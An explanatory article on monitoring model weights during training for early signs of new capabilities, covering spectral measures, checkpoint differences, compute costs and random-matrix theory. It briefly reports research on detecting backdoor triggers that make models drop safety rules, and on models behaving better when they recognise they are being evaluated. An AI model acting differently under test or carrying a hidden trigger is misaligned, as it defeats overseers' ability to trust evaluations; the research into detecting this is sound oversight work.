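# Watching model weights for early signs of new capabilities during training

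## What is being proposed, and why watch weights instead of behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In a training run, a program feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicted each token (the loss), changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

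During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Pythia, a family of small open models widely used in research, has 154 checkpoints per run: one before training starts, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000 (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*).

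The proposal is to compute a few numbers from the weights at each checkpoint, without running the model, and to raise an alarm when they change in a way that tends to come before a new ability. The developer could then look for the ability early, change the training data or stop the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the underlying worry that if an ability can arrive after only a little more training, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

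### Weight matrices and attention heads

Most of the weights are in matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each position in the text has a vector, and each layer adds to it using two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately.

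An attention head has four matrices. Two of them turn the vector at each position into a "query" and a "key". The head multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, and it attends more to positions whose keys give a larger product. The other two matrices, "value" and "output", determine what the head copies from those positions. In the basic design, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, and so do the output and value matrices. Researchers therefore often study two combined matrices per head: the query-key matrix, which determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix, which determines what it copies.

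### Singular values

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Those two directions are perpendicular, and every other vector is a mixture of them, so the factors 3 and 1, called the matrix's singular values, describe all the stretching it can do. A matrix of any size has perpendicular directions like these, each with its own stretching factor, although the output usually points in a different direction from the input. The full list of factors, largest first, is called the spectrum.

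If training now adds 1 to every entry, the rows become (3, 2) and (2, 3). The vector (1, 1) goes to (5, 5), and (1, −1) still doesn't move. All four entries have changed, but only one singular value has, from 3 to 5. In a real matrix with millions of entries, a coordinated change can be far too small to notice in any single entry and still visibly increase the largest singular value. A common summary of the singular values is the stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates. Here the stable rank falls from 10/9 (about 1.11) to 26/25 (1.04).

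### Mechanisms, capabilities and sudden jumps

A mechanism, or circuit, is the part of a network's weights that carries out a particular computation. A capability is something the model can do, as measured by its behaviour on a task. The two can appear at different times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested public checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the ability to continue a repeated sequence. That ability relies on a head that attends to the previous token. After one billion tokens of training, the head had formed, scoring 0.22 against Howe's threshold of 0.10. The copying ability scored −0.14 at that point, below the threshold of 2 for counting it as present, which it reached by 21 billion tokens.

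Mechanisms can also change while behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which the components that implement an algorithm change during training but the algorithm persists. An alarm triggered by such a change would have detected a real event in the weights, but not a new capability.

The case for an early warning is strongest if capabilities arrive suddenly, and whether they do has been disputed for years. The dispute began with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where scores in the GPT-3 family stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (another word for weights).

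Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced the jump. If an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the rest, all-or-nothing scoring gives a success rate of about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate rises from 3% to 59%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had marked in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the curves became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models were above chance under the original score.

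Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility but thought it at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two exam-style tests with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct choice, and the turning point remained. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The models' scores still fell into separate clusters when measured on a continuous scale.

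Baherwani and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how abilities appear within a single model during training. They took Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and tracked the probability of the correct next token on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated list. The probability stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a different point in training for each seed. In some small models it never jumped. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it produced most of the missing performance, which ties the jump to a change inside the network. But the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, and a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a linear scale, so some of the build-up may have gone unseen.

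Scoring therefore explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that averaging easy and hard questions can also produce false jumps. It holds that a claim of emergence is stronger when it survives changes of metric, question set and prompt, as well as a check on the mechanism. If a jump is an artefact, an alarm could use a finer behavioural score without anyone examining the weights. Any advance notice has to come from inside the network only when behaviour really is flat until the end.

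### What counts as data-free, and how much an alarm claims

A data-free signal is a number computed from checkpoints alone, without running the model on any input. That rules out the loss, the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) and the activations (the intermediate values inside a running network). It also rules out Howe's score for the previous-token head, because measuring where a head attends requires running the model on text.

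The term "data-free" is often used more loosely than this. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) calls its method data-free because it needs no training data. The method subtracts the weights of a base model from those of a fine-tuned version (one trained further on new material) and takes the leading singular directions of the difference. These steps are data-free in the strict sense, but the monitoring step is not, because it compares those directions with the model's activations on users' prompts.

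An alarm can also be more or less informative. The least informative kind indicates only that something changed. Even this requires a baseline, because the weights change at every step and a notable change has to stand out from the run's ordinary drift.

A stronger claim is that a particular mechanism is forming, such as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This claim depends on earlier evidence that the pattern in the weights performs that function. Researchers usually get this evidence by switching off the component and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

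The strongest claim is a forecast that a capability will appear by a given training step. Howe requires the forecaster to raise at most one alarm per run and to give a range of steps for the arrival, the lead time (how many steps pass between alarm and capability) and the rate of false alarms on runs where the capability never appears. Howe trained small two-layer models on an artificial language and fixed a rule in advance that copying would follow 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head crossed its threshold. The rule was right on all ten new runs with a wider model, and it raised no alarm on three runs that could not learn to copy. Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying. On ten runs where copying could not develop, the head formed anyway and triggered a false alarm every time.

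These signals all came from running the models, so they are not direct evidence about singular values. They do show that understanding a mechanism is far from being able to forecast one. Most studies cited as evidence for early warning did not try to forecast. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually study the finished mechanism first and then trace it back through saved checkpoints, knowing what they will find.

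### What reading the weights would avoid

The main attraction of watching weights is that nobody has to choose test inputs. A behavioural test begins with a guess about what the model might be able to do. Wei and colleagues conceded that the full range of tasks a language model can perform from a few examples is probably unknown, and a developer cannot write a test for an ability nobody has thought of. A test can confirm that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

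One example is a backdoor, a secret trigger planted in training that makes a model drop its safety rules. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to find one from a model's activations, using a standard method for picking out the main directions of variation. The method separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have none. One of the singular directions they had taken from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly. They derived this direction from the weights alone, but it ranked twelfth in its matrix, and they needed triggered prompts to determine what it was for.

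Reading weights also makes it practical to look at every checkpoint, because it takes much less compute than a full round of testing. Even for their simple tasks, Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when a skill appeared, rather than testing all 154 checkpoints of each run. Binary search works only if the model keeps a skill once it has learned it. That held for the tasks they checked, but Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training.

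Watching weights also helps with models that recognise tests, because a model that is never run can't change its behaviour for the test. Recent models do behave differently when tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted the results a good deal, whether or not the stated purpose was true.

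Anthropic's newest models show something similar. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic gave little indication of which way those choices went. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%. Peralice calls the experiment very tentative. The line may have had an effect, when the word "evaluation" alone did not at OpenAI, because it named what was being measured.

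All of this concerns finished models. A checkpoint from early in training can barely continue a repeated list, so it cannot tell when it is being tested. This advantage therefore matters mostly near the end of a training run and during the fine-tuning that follows.

### A change without a meaning

However, a change in the weights can't be interpreted until someone has linked it to behaviour. The earlier matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both have singular values 3 and 1. But the second matrix triples (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, while the first does the reverse. If training turned one into the other, the singular values would be the same before and after. The directions that go with those values would reveal the difference, but someone would still have to find out which inputs point along them.

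Having the complete weights does not remove the difficulty. *Mixed Signals* (2026) gave language models the weights of small networks trained on recordings of brain and heart activity, and asked what each network had learned to do. The best model scored 0.33, but it also scored 0.29 on control networks that had not been trained on any task, so it was guessing. Another model usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and named the best-known task for it, whatever the weights contained. This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because a language model reading raw numbers is a poor substitute for a purpose-built spectral measure, but it does show that a network's function is not obvious from its weights.

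To link a pattern in the weights to behaviour, researchers have to run some model on some inputs at least once. If they already understand a mechanism, they can do this with earlier models and then look for the same pattern in new checkpoints without any data. Howe limits the forecasts to named capabilities whose precursors are known. An ability that nobody has foreseen has no known pattern to look for, so a data-free alarm can detect only that something changed.

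## Which signals can be computed from checkpoints alone, and what do they cost?

Even an alarm that detects only change has to track some number, such as the singular values of a matrix. Researchers have computed these for four kinds of matrix: a single weight matrix, the combined matrices of an attention head, the difference between two checkpoints, and a stack of several successive differences. Each can reveal changes that don't show up in the others.

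### The spectrum of a single matrix

Let σ₁, σ₂, … stand for the singular values of a matrix, largest first. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, computed four summaries of them during the training of language models with 60 to 350 million parameters:

- Stable rank, as before, is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².
- Effective rank starts from each value's share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. If n directions are equally strong, the effective rank is n. For singular values of 3 and 1, it is 1.75.
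- Spectral gap is (σ₁ − σ₂) / σ₁, the relative lead of the largest value over the next.
- Threshold rank is the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff, which they set at 0.1.

Stable rank and effective rank are both soft counts of directions, but they can disagree widely because stable rank squares the singular values, which gives small ones almost no weight unless there are very many of them. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. The squares add up to 200 and the largest square is 100, so the stable rank is 2. The unsquared values add up to 110, of which the largest is only 9%, and the effective rank is about 89. A matrix with two singular values of 10 and no others has the same stable rank, but its effective rank is also 2.

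An alarm's sensitivity depends on which of these measures it uses. Suppose a new mechanism strengthens one of the hundred weak directions from 1 to 5. The spectral gap falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the stable rank rises from 2 to 2.24, but the effective rank falls only from 89 to 87, which would be easy to overlook. The stable rank rises because the growing direction is not yet the largest. If the largest direction grows instead, the stable rank falls, so an alarm triggered only by a drop in stable rank would miss cases like the first.

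Effective rank shows how many directions a matrix uses better than stable rank does. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) compressed language models by keeping only the leading directions of each matrix. Quality held up when the number of directions kept matched the effective rank, and fell sharply when it was lower. Stable rank did not indicate this threshold, because it can stay near 1 while many directions are active.

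These summaries carry no information about directions, and most don't depend on overall size either. Doubling every entry leaves the stable rank, effective rank and spectral gap unchanged. The threshold rank does depend on overall size, so it can rise just because the weights have grown overall.

Effective rank is also only loosely linked to ability. In a model with 257 million parameters, Andriianov and colleagues changed the form of weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the weights during training. The average effective rank fell by a factor of 2.17, but the loss on held-out text rose by only 1.1%. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared 108 small models that differed in size, amount of data and training settings. It found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the network's final vectors into scores for the next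 token, was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance on tasks.

Shivagunde and colleagues used 90 checkpoints to test how well such measures predict average task scores for model sizes left out of the fit. Predictions from eight geometric and spectral measures had a correlation of 0.50 with the true scores, compared with 0.87 for held-out loss and 0.91 for the two combined. Their full set of measures included some that require running the model, so spectra alone may have contributed less.

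Spectra can still reveal overfitting during training. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) tracked stable and effective rank every 1,000 steps in ten runs of a three-billion-parameter model. Among the runs that used the optimizer Muon, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix distinguished the overfitting models from the rest.

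Another summary, the heavy-tail exponent, describes how quickly the large singular values thin out when they follow a power law. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, with more unusually large values.

### Query-key and output-value products

An attention head can learn something important without any change in the spectra of its separate matrices. For example, if a head's query matrix triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second alone, while its key matrix does the reverse, their product has singular values 3 and 3. If training then changes the key matrix to match the query matrix, each matrix still has singular values 3 and 1, but the product's become 9 and 1, and its stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01. The head, which had weighed both coordinates equally, now attends almost entirely by the first.

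It therefore makes sense to compute the singular value spectrum of the product M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. *SVD-Attention* (2026) decomposes M directly. Each singular value belongs to a pair of directions, one for the position that attends and one for the position it attends to, and measures how strongly the attention score rises when both positions match their directions.

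The output-value matrix has a similar interpretation. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, treats one direction in each pair as what the head takes in and the other as what it adds to the network's vectors. The singular value is the gain between them. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tracked a related rank measure of both products during training to look for emerging low-rank structure.

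In GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI, M has 768 rows and columns, but each head works in only 64 dimensions, so at most 64 of M's 768 singular values are above zero. A program can use QR factorization to write each of the two tall, narrow matrices that form M as a set of perpendicular unit directions times a 64-by-64 matrix. The perpendicular directions don't affect lengths, so the product of the two 64-by-64 matrices has the same non-zero singular values as M. For one GPT-2 head, this takes about 14 million arithmetic operations instead of 1.2 billion.

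These products can also be expressed in terms of tokens. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) multiplies the query-key matrix on both sides by the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for each token. This gives a table of how strongly each token would attend to every other. A similar table for the output-value matrix gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of every possible next token. Both tables can be computed from weights alone. But they describe a head acting directly on token vectors, and in later layers a head's input also contains the output of earlier heads. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so no single product gives the attention score at every distance.

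Deciding whether a head's spectrum is unusual requires a baseline, because random matrices also have a spread of singular values, called the noise bulk. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, simulated this baseline for GPT-2. The product of two random matrices had a wider bulk than the standard formula for a single matrix gives, so a monitor using that formula would flag some random singular values as learned.

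The post then compared the trained model with the baseline. A few heads, mostly in early layers, had singular values far outside the bulk. Most heads in this working language model had close to the number of active directions that the random baseline predicts, so a head can evidently be trained without standing out on this measure. The post could not establish what the outlying heads do and left that to studies of their attention patterns.

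### The difference between two checkpoints

For each matrix, subtracting an earlier checkpoint from a later one gives ΔW = W_later − W_earlier, which contains only what changed between them. All the summaries above can also be computed on ΔW.

When the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) became (3, 2) and (2, 3), its stable rank moved only from 1.11 to 1.04. The difference between the two matrices shows the change more clearly. Its entries are all 1 and its singular values are 2 and 0, so its stable rank is exactly 1 and the change was clearly confined to one direction. The difference also reveals changes that don't affect a matrix's singular values. When (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the singular values stay at 3 and 1, but the difference has singular values of 2 and 2.

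A short interval between checkpoints dates a change more precisely, while a long one gives a slow change time to build up. Shivagunde and colleagues used both, comparing consecutive checkpoints and also the last with the first. If training makes a change and then undoes it between two checkpoints, their difference won't show it. Rounding can also hide slight changes in the weights, because a common 16-bit format for saving them keeps only two or three significant digits.

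The main weakness of a difference between two checkpoints is that it mixes any new mechanism with improvements to old ones, shrinkage from weight decay and random variation from the choice of training text. Its overall size also grows with the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A single difference doesn't show which movements were sustained, so a monitor needs several in a row.

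### The update window

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, stacks several consecutive differences and examines them together. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract each checkpoint from the next, and write the changes to all the model's weights as one long row. If the model has p weights, the row has p entries.
2. Stack W of these rows to form the update window, a matrix X with W rows and p columns.
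3. Take the dot product of every pair of rows, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. These dot products form a W-by-W matrix, G = XXᵀ.
4. Find the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Their square roots are the singular values of X. Divide each singular value by the next one down, and find the largest of these ratios. Its position is called k*.

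With W = 10, G has only 100 entries, however large the model is.

Suppose a model has three weights and its updates are (4, 3, 0), (4, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot product of the first update with itself is 16 + 9 = 25, and the same is true of the second. The dot product of the first with the second is 16 − 9 = 7. The third has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other two. G therefore has rows (25, 7, 0), (7, 25, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

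This matrix multiplies (1, 1, 0) by 32, (1, −1, 0) by 18 and (0, 0, 1) by 1. Those are the eigenvalues, and their square roots, 5.66, 4.24 and 1, are the singular values of the window. The ratios between neighbours are 5.66 / 4.24 = 1.33 and 4.24 / 1 = 4.24. The larger ratio comes after the second singular value, so k* = 2. This is because most of the movement in the updates was a steady drift in the first weight and a swing back and forth in the second.

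In the same example, reordering the three updates does not change the singular values, so they cannot be used to tell whether a direction appeared early or late in the window. Reversing the sign of any update does not change them either, so a window in which training makes a change and then reverses it has the same singular values as one in which training makes the change twice.

Timing is also coarse. Xu saved checkpoints every 200 steps, so a window of ten differences between consecutive checkpoints covered 2,000 steps. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the same window would cover 10,000 steps, or 7% of the run.

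Changes in a small mechanism can be hard to detect in such a long row. The four matrices of one GPT-2 head hold about 197,000 of the model's 124 million weights. If all weights moved by similar amounts, that head would account for only 0.16% of an update's squared length. Xu also computed the ratios separately for groups of layers. A monitor could do the same for each head, but there would be many more numbers to watch.

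Some ratio is always the largest, so k* needs interpretation. Xu at first took it to mark the boundary between coherent learning and random noise. Xu revised this view in a follow-up, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), after calculating that every singular value in the window was far above the level that noise could explain. On the newer account, the largest ratio separates the dominant directions of learning from weaker but real ones. That makes k* less useful as a count of what a model is learning, because a new mechanism could grow for some time among the weaker directions without changing it.

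### Random projection

The update window needs the last W updates, which take up a lot of storage for a large model. Random projection replaces each update with a short list of numbers. The program generates, say, 100 random vectors, each with as many entries as the update, and stores only the update's dot product with each vector. Each number depends on the whole update, so two updates that point in similar directions tend to produce similar lists.

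The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the distances between the lists stay close to the distances between the original vectors, up to a common scale. The required list length depends on the number of original vectors and the accuracy wanted, not on the number of weights in the model. Xu regenerates the random vectors from a saved seed as needed instead of storing them.

Xu measured the resulting error on a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, using windows of ten updates. With 100 numbers per update, the ratio between the second and third singular values was off by 7.4% on average and by 20.2% at worst. With 1,000 numbers, the average error fell to 2.5% and the worst to 6.4%.

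Whether a 7.4% error is acceptable depends on how far the ratio is above 1, its value when two neighbouring singular values are equal. In the story model the ratio averaged 1.36, so a typical error is a little over a quarter of the margin above 1. For GPT-2 the error was smaller, at 5.7%, but the ratio averaged only about 1.08, so the error was about three quarters of the margin. Xu's conclusion that 100 numbers are enough for a window of ten looks too optimistic for a signal as weak as GPT-2's. Even 500 numbers left an average error of 3.1%, or about two fifths of the margin. Overlapping windows share most of their updates, so their errors may be similar and the trend more reliable than any single value, but Xu's error figures are not enough to tell.

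Projection also discards the location of the change, so the 100 numbers can show that training has taken a new direction but not which matrices are responsible.

### What a full scan costs

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful test case because its size and design are unfavourable for watching weights. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model that sends each token through only a small part of the network. Only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights are active for any one token (DeepSeek, 2026), but a scan has to cover all 1.6 trillion.

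The estimate below assumes that all the weights are in square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which gives about 95,000 matrices. Real matrices vary in shape, but 4,096 is a reasonable middle size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient GPU-Centered Singular Value Decomposition Using the Divide-and-Conquer Method* that the most computationally demanding step in decomposing a matrix with n rows and columns takes about (8/3)n³ operations. For n = 4,096, that is 180 billion operations per matrix, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ for the whole model.

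A training step takes about six operations per active weight per token. If each step processes 10 million tokens, which is modest for a model this large, it takes 6 × 49 billion × 10 million, or 2.9 × 10¹⁸, operations.

| Signal | Operations | Share of one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of every matrix, or of every checkpoint difference | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.6% |
| Update window of ten, exact dot products | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 0.001% |
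| Update window of ten, projected to 100 numbers | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.01% |

Projection saves storage but takes ten times as much arithmetic as the exact method, not counting the work of generating random numbers. For each new update, projection computes 100 dot products, one with each random vector, while the exact method computes ten, one with each update in the window. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of this model takes up 3.2 terabytes, so the eleven checkpoints needed for a window of ten differences take up 35 terabytes. The projected version takes up a few thousand bytes.

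Operation counts understate how long the full scan takes relative to training, because graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster at training than at decomposing matrices. *Performant Unified GPU Kernels for Portable Singular Value Computation* (Ringoot, Alomairy and colleagues, 2025) lists a peak of 67 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The program it describes does not use the chip's tensor cores, the specialised circuits that make training fast. Suppose the decomposition reaches a tenth of that peak, while training runs at 400 trillion operations per second with the tensor cores. The scan then takes about 43 minutes on one GPU, and the training step about two hours. A scan every 1,000 steps would add roughly 0.04% to the run's GPU time. If the decomposition ran ten times slower, scanning would still add less than 0.4%.

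These figures cover singular values only. Finding the directions too takes several times more computation, so a monitor might do that only for matrices whose spectra have changed. Lower precision would not help much, because Ringoot and colleagues found 16-bit calculations no faster than 32-bit ones on the H100. The 16-bit errors also reached about 1%, compared with about one part in ten million at 32 bits.

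Whether the full scan saves GPU time compared with testing behaviour depends on the test. The scan uses about as much GPU time as running the model on ten million tokens, if the model runs as efficiently as it does in training. That is less than a broad set of evaluations with long answers would need, but far more than a quick check for one known skill. The update window needs little GPU time compared with either.

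The scan also produces 95,000 spectra that someone has to interpret. If ordinary drift pushed one matrix in a thousand past the alarm threshold, each scan would flag about 95 matrices in which nothing new had formed.

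## Why might a mechanism show in the weights before it works?

Monitoring weights can give advance warning only if a growing mechanism stands out from the rest of its weight matrix before it affects behaviour. Random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, explains the conditions under which a pattern stands out. Whether it stands out early enough depends on how the mechanism's parts combine, and there the theory is much less developed.

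### When a pattern stands out from the noise

The simplest pattern training can add to a matrix is a rank-one pattern, s·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and s is the pattern's strength. It responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. Each training example contributes a rank-one pattern to the matrix's gradient by pairing the vector that went into the matrix with the error signal that came back. If many examples produce the same pairing, their contributions add up.

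Suppose we add the pattern to an n-by-n matrix of independent random numbers, each with mean zero and variance 1/n. When n is large, the singular values of the random matrix fill the range from 0 to 2. This range is called the noise bulk, and 2 is its edge.

A pattern moves the largest singular value past the edge only if it is strong enough. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché established a sharp threshold for covariance matrices, which describe how the variables in a sample vary together. Researchers call this the BBP transition, after their initials. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived the equivalent result for singular values in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011). For the square matrix above, the threshold is at strength s = 1. The largest singular value stays at 2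 up to that strength and is s + 1/s beyond it. The paper also gives the squared overlap between the top singular direction and the pattern's own direction, which is 1 for a perfect match. This overlap is zero below the threshold and 1 − 1/s² above it.

| Strength of pattern | Largest singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
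| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

Below the threshold, the top direction is the one the random numbers happen to stretch most. Just above the threshold, the outlier is so close to the edge that a monitor could easily miss it.

The threshold is still low compared with the size of the matrix. The squares of the n² random entries add up to about n, and the squares of the pattern's entries add up to s², so at the threshold the pattern accounts for only about 1/n of the total. With 4,096 rows and columns, that is 0.02%. A typical random entry is about 1/64 in size and a typical entry of the pattern is about 1/4,096, so the pattern changes a typical weight by less than 2%.

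But a mechanism can work while it is still hidden in the bulk of the spectrum. Suppose a later component reads exactly along u. When the input is v, that component receives s from the pattern and about 1/64 from the noise. A pattern of strength 0.25 then gives a signal 16 times as large as the noise, while the largest singular value is still 2. A monitor given u and v could detect the pattern just as early by measuring along those directions, but nobody knows them for an unforeseen mechanism.

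The threshold also depends on the noise. If the matrix has four times as many columns as rows, and its entries have variance 1 divided by the number of columns, the edge of the bulk is at 1.5 and the threshold is 0.71. If the random matrix is a rotation, whose singular values are all 1, there is no threshold, and a pattern of strength 0.1 appears as a singular value of 1.05. According to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, a threshold exists if the singular values thin out towards the edge of the bulk, as they do for independent random entries, but not if they pile up there.

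A developer can also remove most of the starting noise by subtracting the first saved checkpoint from later ones. This leaves the change made by training, and the threshold then depends on how random that change is. If its random part is a tenth as large as the starting noise, a pattern of strength 0.1 is enough to reach the threshold. This is a good reason to compute spectra on checkpoint differences as well as on the weights.

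### The threshold during training

In training, the pattern and the noise both change with time. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, derived the moment of crossing for a simple case. A "student" matrix with random starting weights learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" matrix, which consists of one pattern of strength 1. Both are linear, meaning that the output is just the matrix times the input. With unlimited data, each step of size ε multiplies the student's remaining noise by 1 − ε and closes the same fraction ε of the gap to the teacher. For step sizes between 0 and 1, the pattern always leaves the bulk eventually, after this many steps:

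t = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ) / ln(1 − ε)

Here σ is the scale of the starting noise, equal to 1 in the earlier example, and r is the number of rows divided by the number of columns. For a square matrix with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the answer is 69 steps. Tripling the noise raises this to 138 steps, and cutting the noise to a tenth of its original scale lowers it to about 10.

These formulas also show that when the outlier appears at step 69, the student has learned half of the teacher's pattern and still has half of its original noise. The loss depends on the square of the remaining error, so it has already fallen by three quarters. If the initial noise is a tenth as large, the outlier appears when the student has learned 9% of the pattern and the loss has fallen by 17%. The outlier doesn't provide early warning in either case, because in this model any progress on the pattern immediately lowers the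 loss.

Only the linear model has an exact solution for all of training. For networks with nonlinear steps, Park and colleagues calculated the effect of a single update to the first layer and relied on simulations for the rest. They also trained small networks to estimate people's ages from about 20,000 photographs of faces. Runs with different random starts came to share leading singular directions in the first layer at settings that gave a low final error, but where learning was too weak, the directions overlapped no more than expected by chance. This links the spectrum to successful learning, but because the comparison was between settings, it does not show how far in advance the spectrum would signal a new capability.

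The same experiment revealed a likely source of false alarms. When the step size was somewhat too large, the runs again shared a leading direction, but it matched the main direction of variation in the photographs. The networks had picked up a property of their inputs and learned little about age.

An outlier can also disappear. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, studied a linear model with random errors in its training targets and inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The model learns the underlying pattern quickly along the directions where inputs vary most. It learns slowly along the others and absorbs a lot of the random error there, which widens the bulk. Depending on how strong the pattern is, the outlier may never appear, appear and stay, or appear and later sink back into the bulk.

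In the last case, the pattern keeps growing throughout training in this model, but the noise around it grows more. A monitor should therefore not treat the loss of an outlier as evidence that the model has unlearned something, and one that scans only late checkpoints could miss the pattern. Coeurdoux and colleagues derived an exact condition for when an outlier exists, but the division into three cases is a conjecture based on numerical results. To make the problem solvable, they also analysed the weight matrix plus its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) instead of the weight matrix's singular values.

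### Parts that grow before they pay off

In the linear models, a half-formed pattern has half its full effect, but this may not hold for a mechanism with several parts. Suppose a behaviour needs two parts in separate matrices, with strengths a and b, and its effect on the output is their product, ab. An induction head works roughly like this, because one head has to record the previous token before another can use that information.

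Let both parts start at 0.01, and let the loss be ½(1 − ab)², which is lowest when ab = 1. Gradient descent then changes a in proportion to b(1 − ab), and b in proportion to a(1 − ab). Each part is nearly useless while the other is small, so both grow slowly at first. With a learning rate of 0.001, training goes as follows:

| Step | Strength of each part | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
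| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 1% |
| 3,250 | 25% | 6% |
| 4,600 | 70% | 50% |
| 5,700 | 95% | 90% |

The parts develop well before the behaviour, but a monitor can detect them only once they leave the bulk. If each part's full strength is four times the threshold for its matrix, both parts become visible at 25% strength, around step 3,250, about 1,350 steps before the behaviour reaches half strength. If their full strength is only 1.25 times the threshold, they become visible at 80% strength, when the behaviour is already at 64%. The lead time in this example therefore depends on how far the finished parts will exceed the threshold, which nobody knows in advance for a new mechanism. A mechanism with more parts would give more warning, since four parts at half strength produce only 6% of the behaviour.

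A sufficiently fine-grained behavioural score would also give a warning, because the behaviour grows from 0.01% to 1% during the first 2,300 steps. Watching the weights has an advantage mainly when nobody knows which behaviour to score, or when random variation in the score hides such small values.

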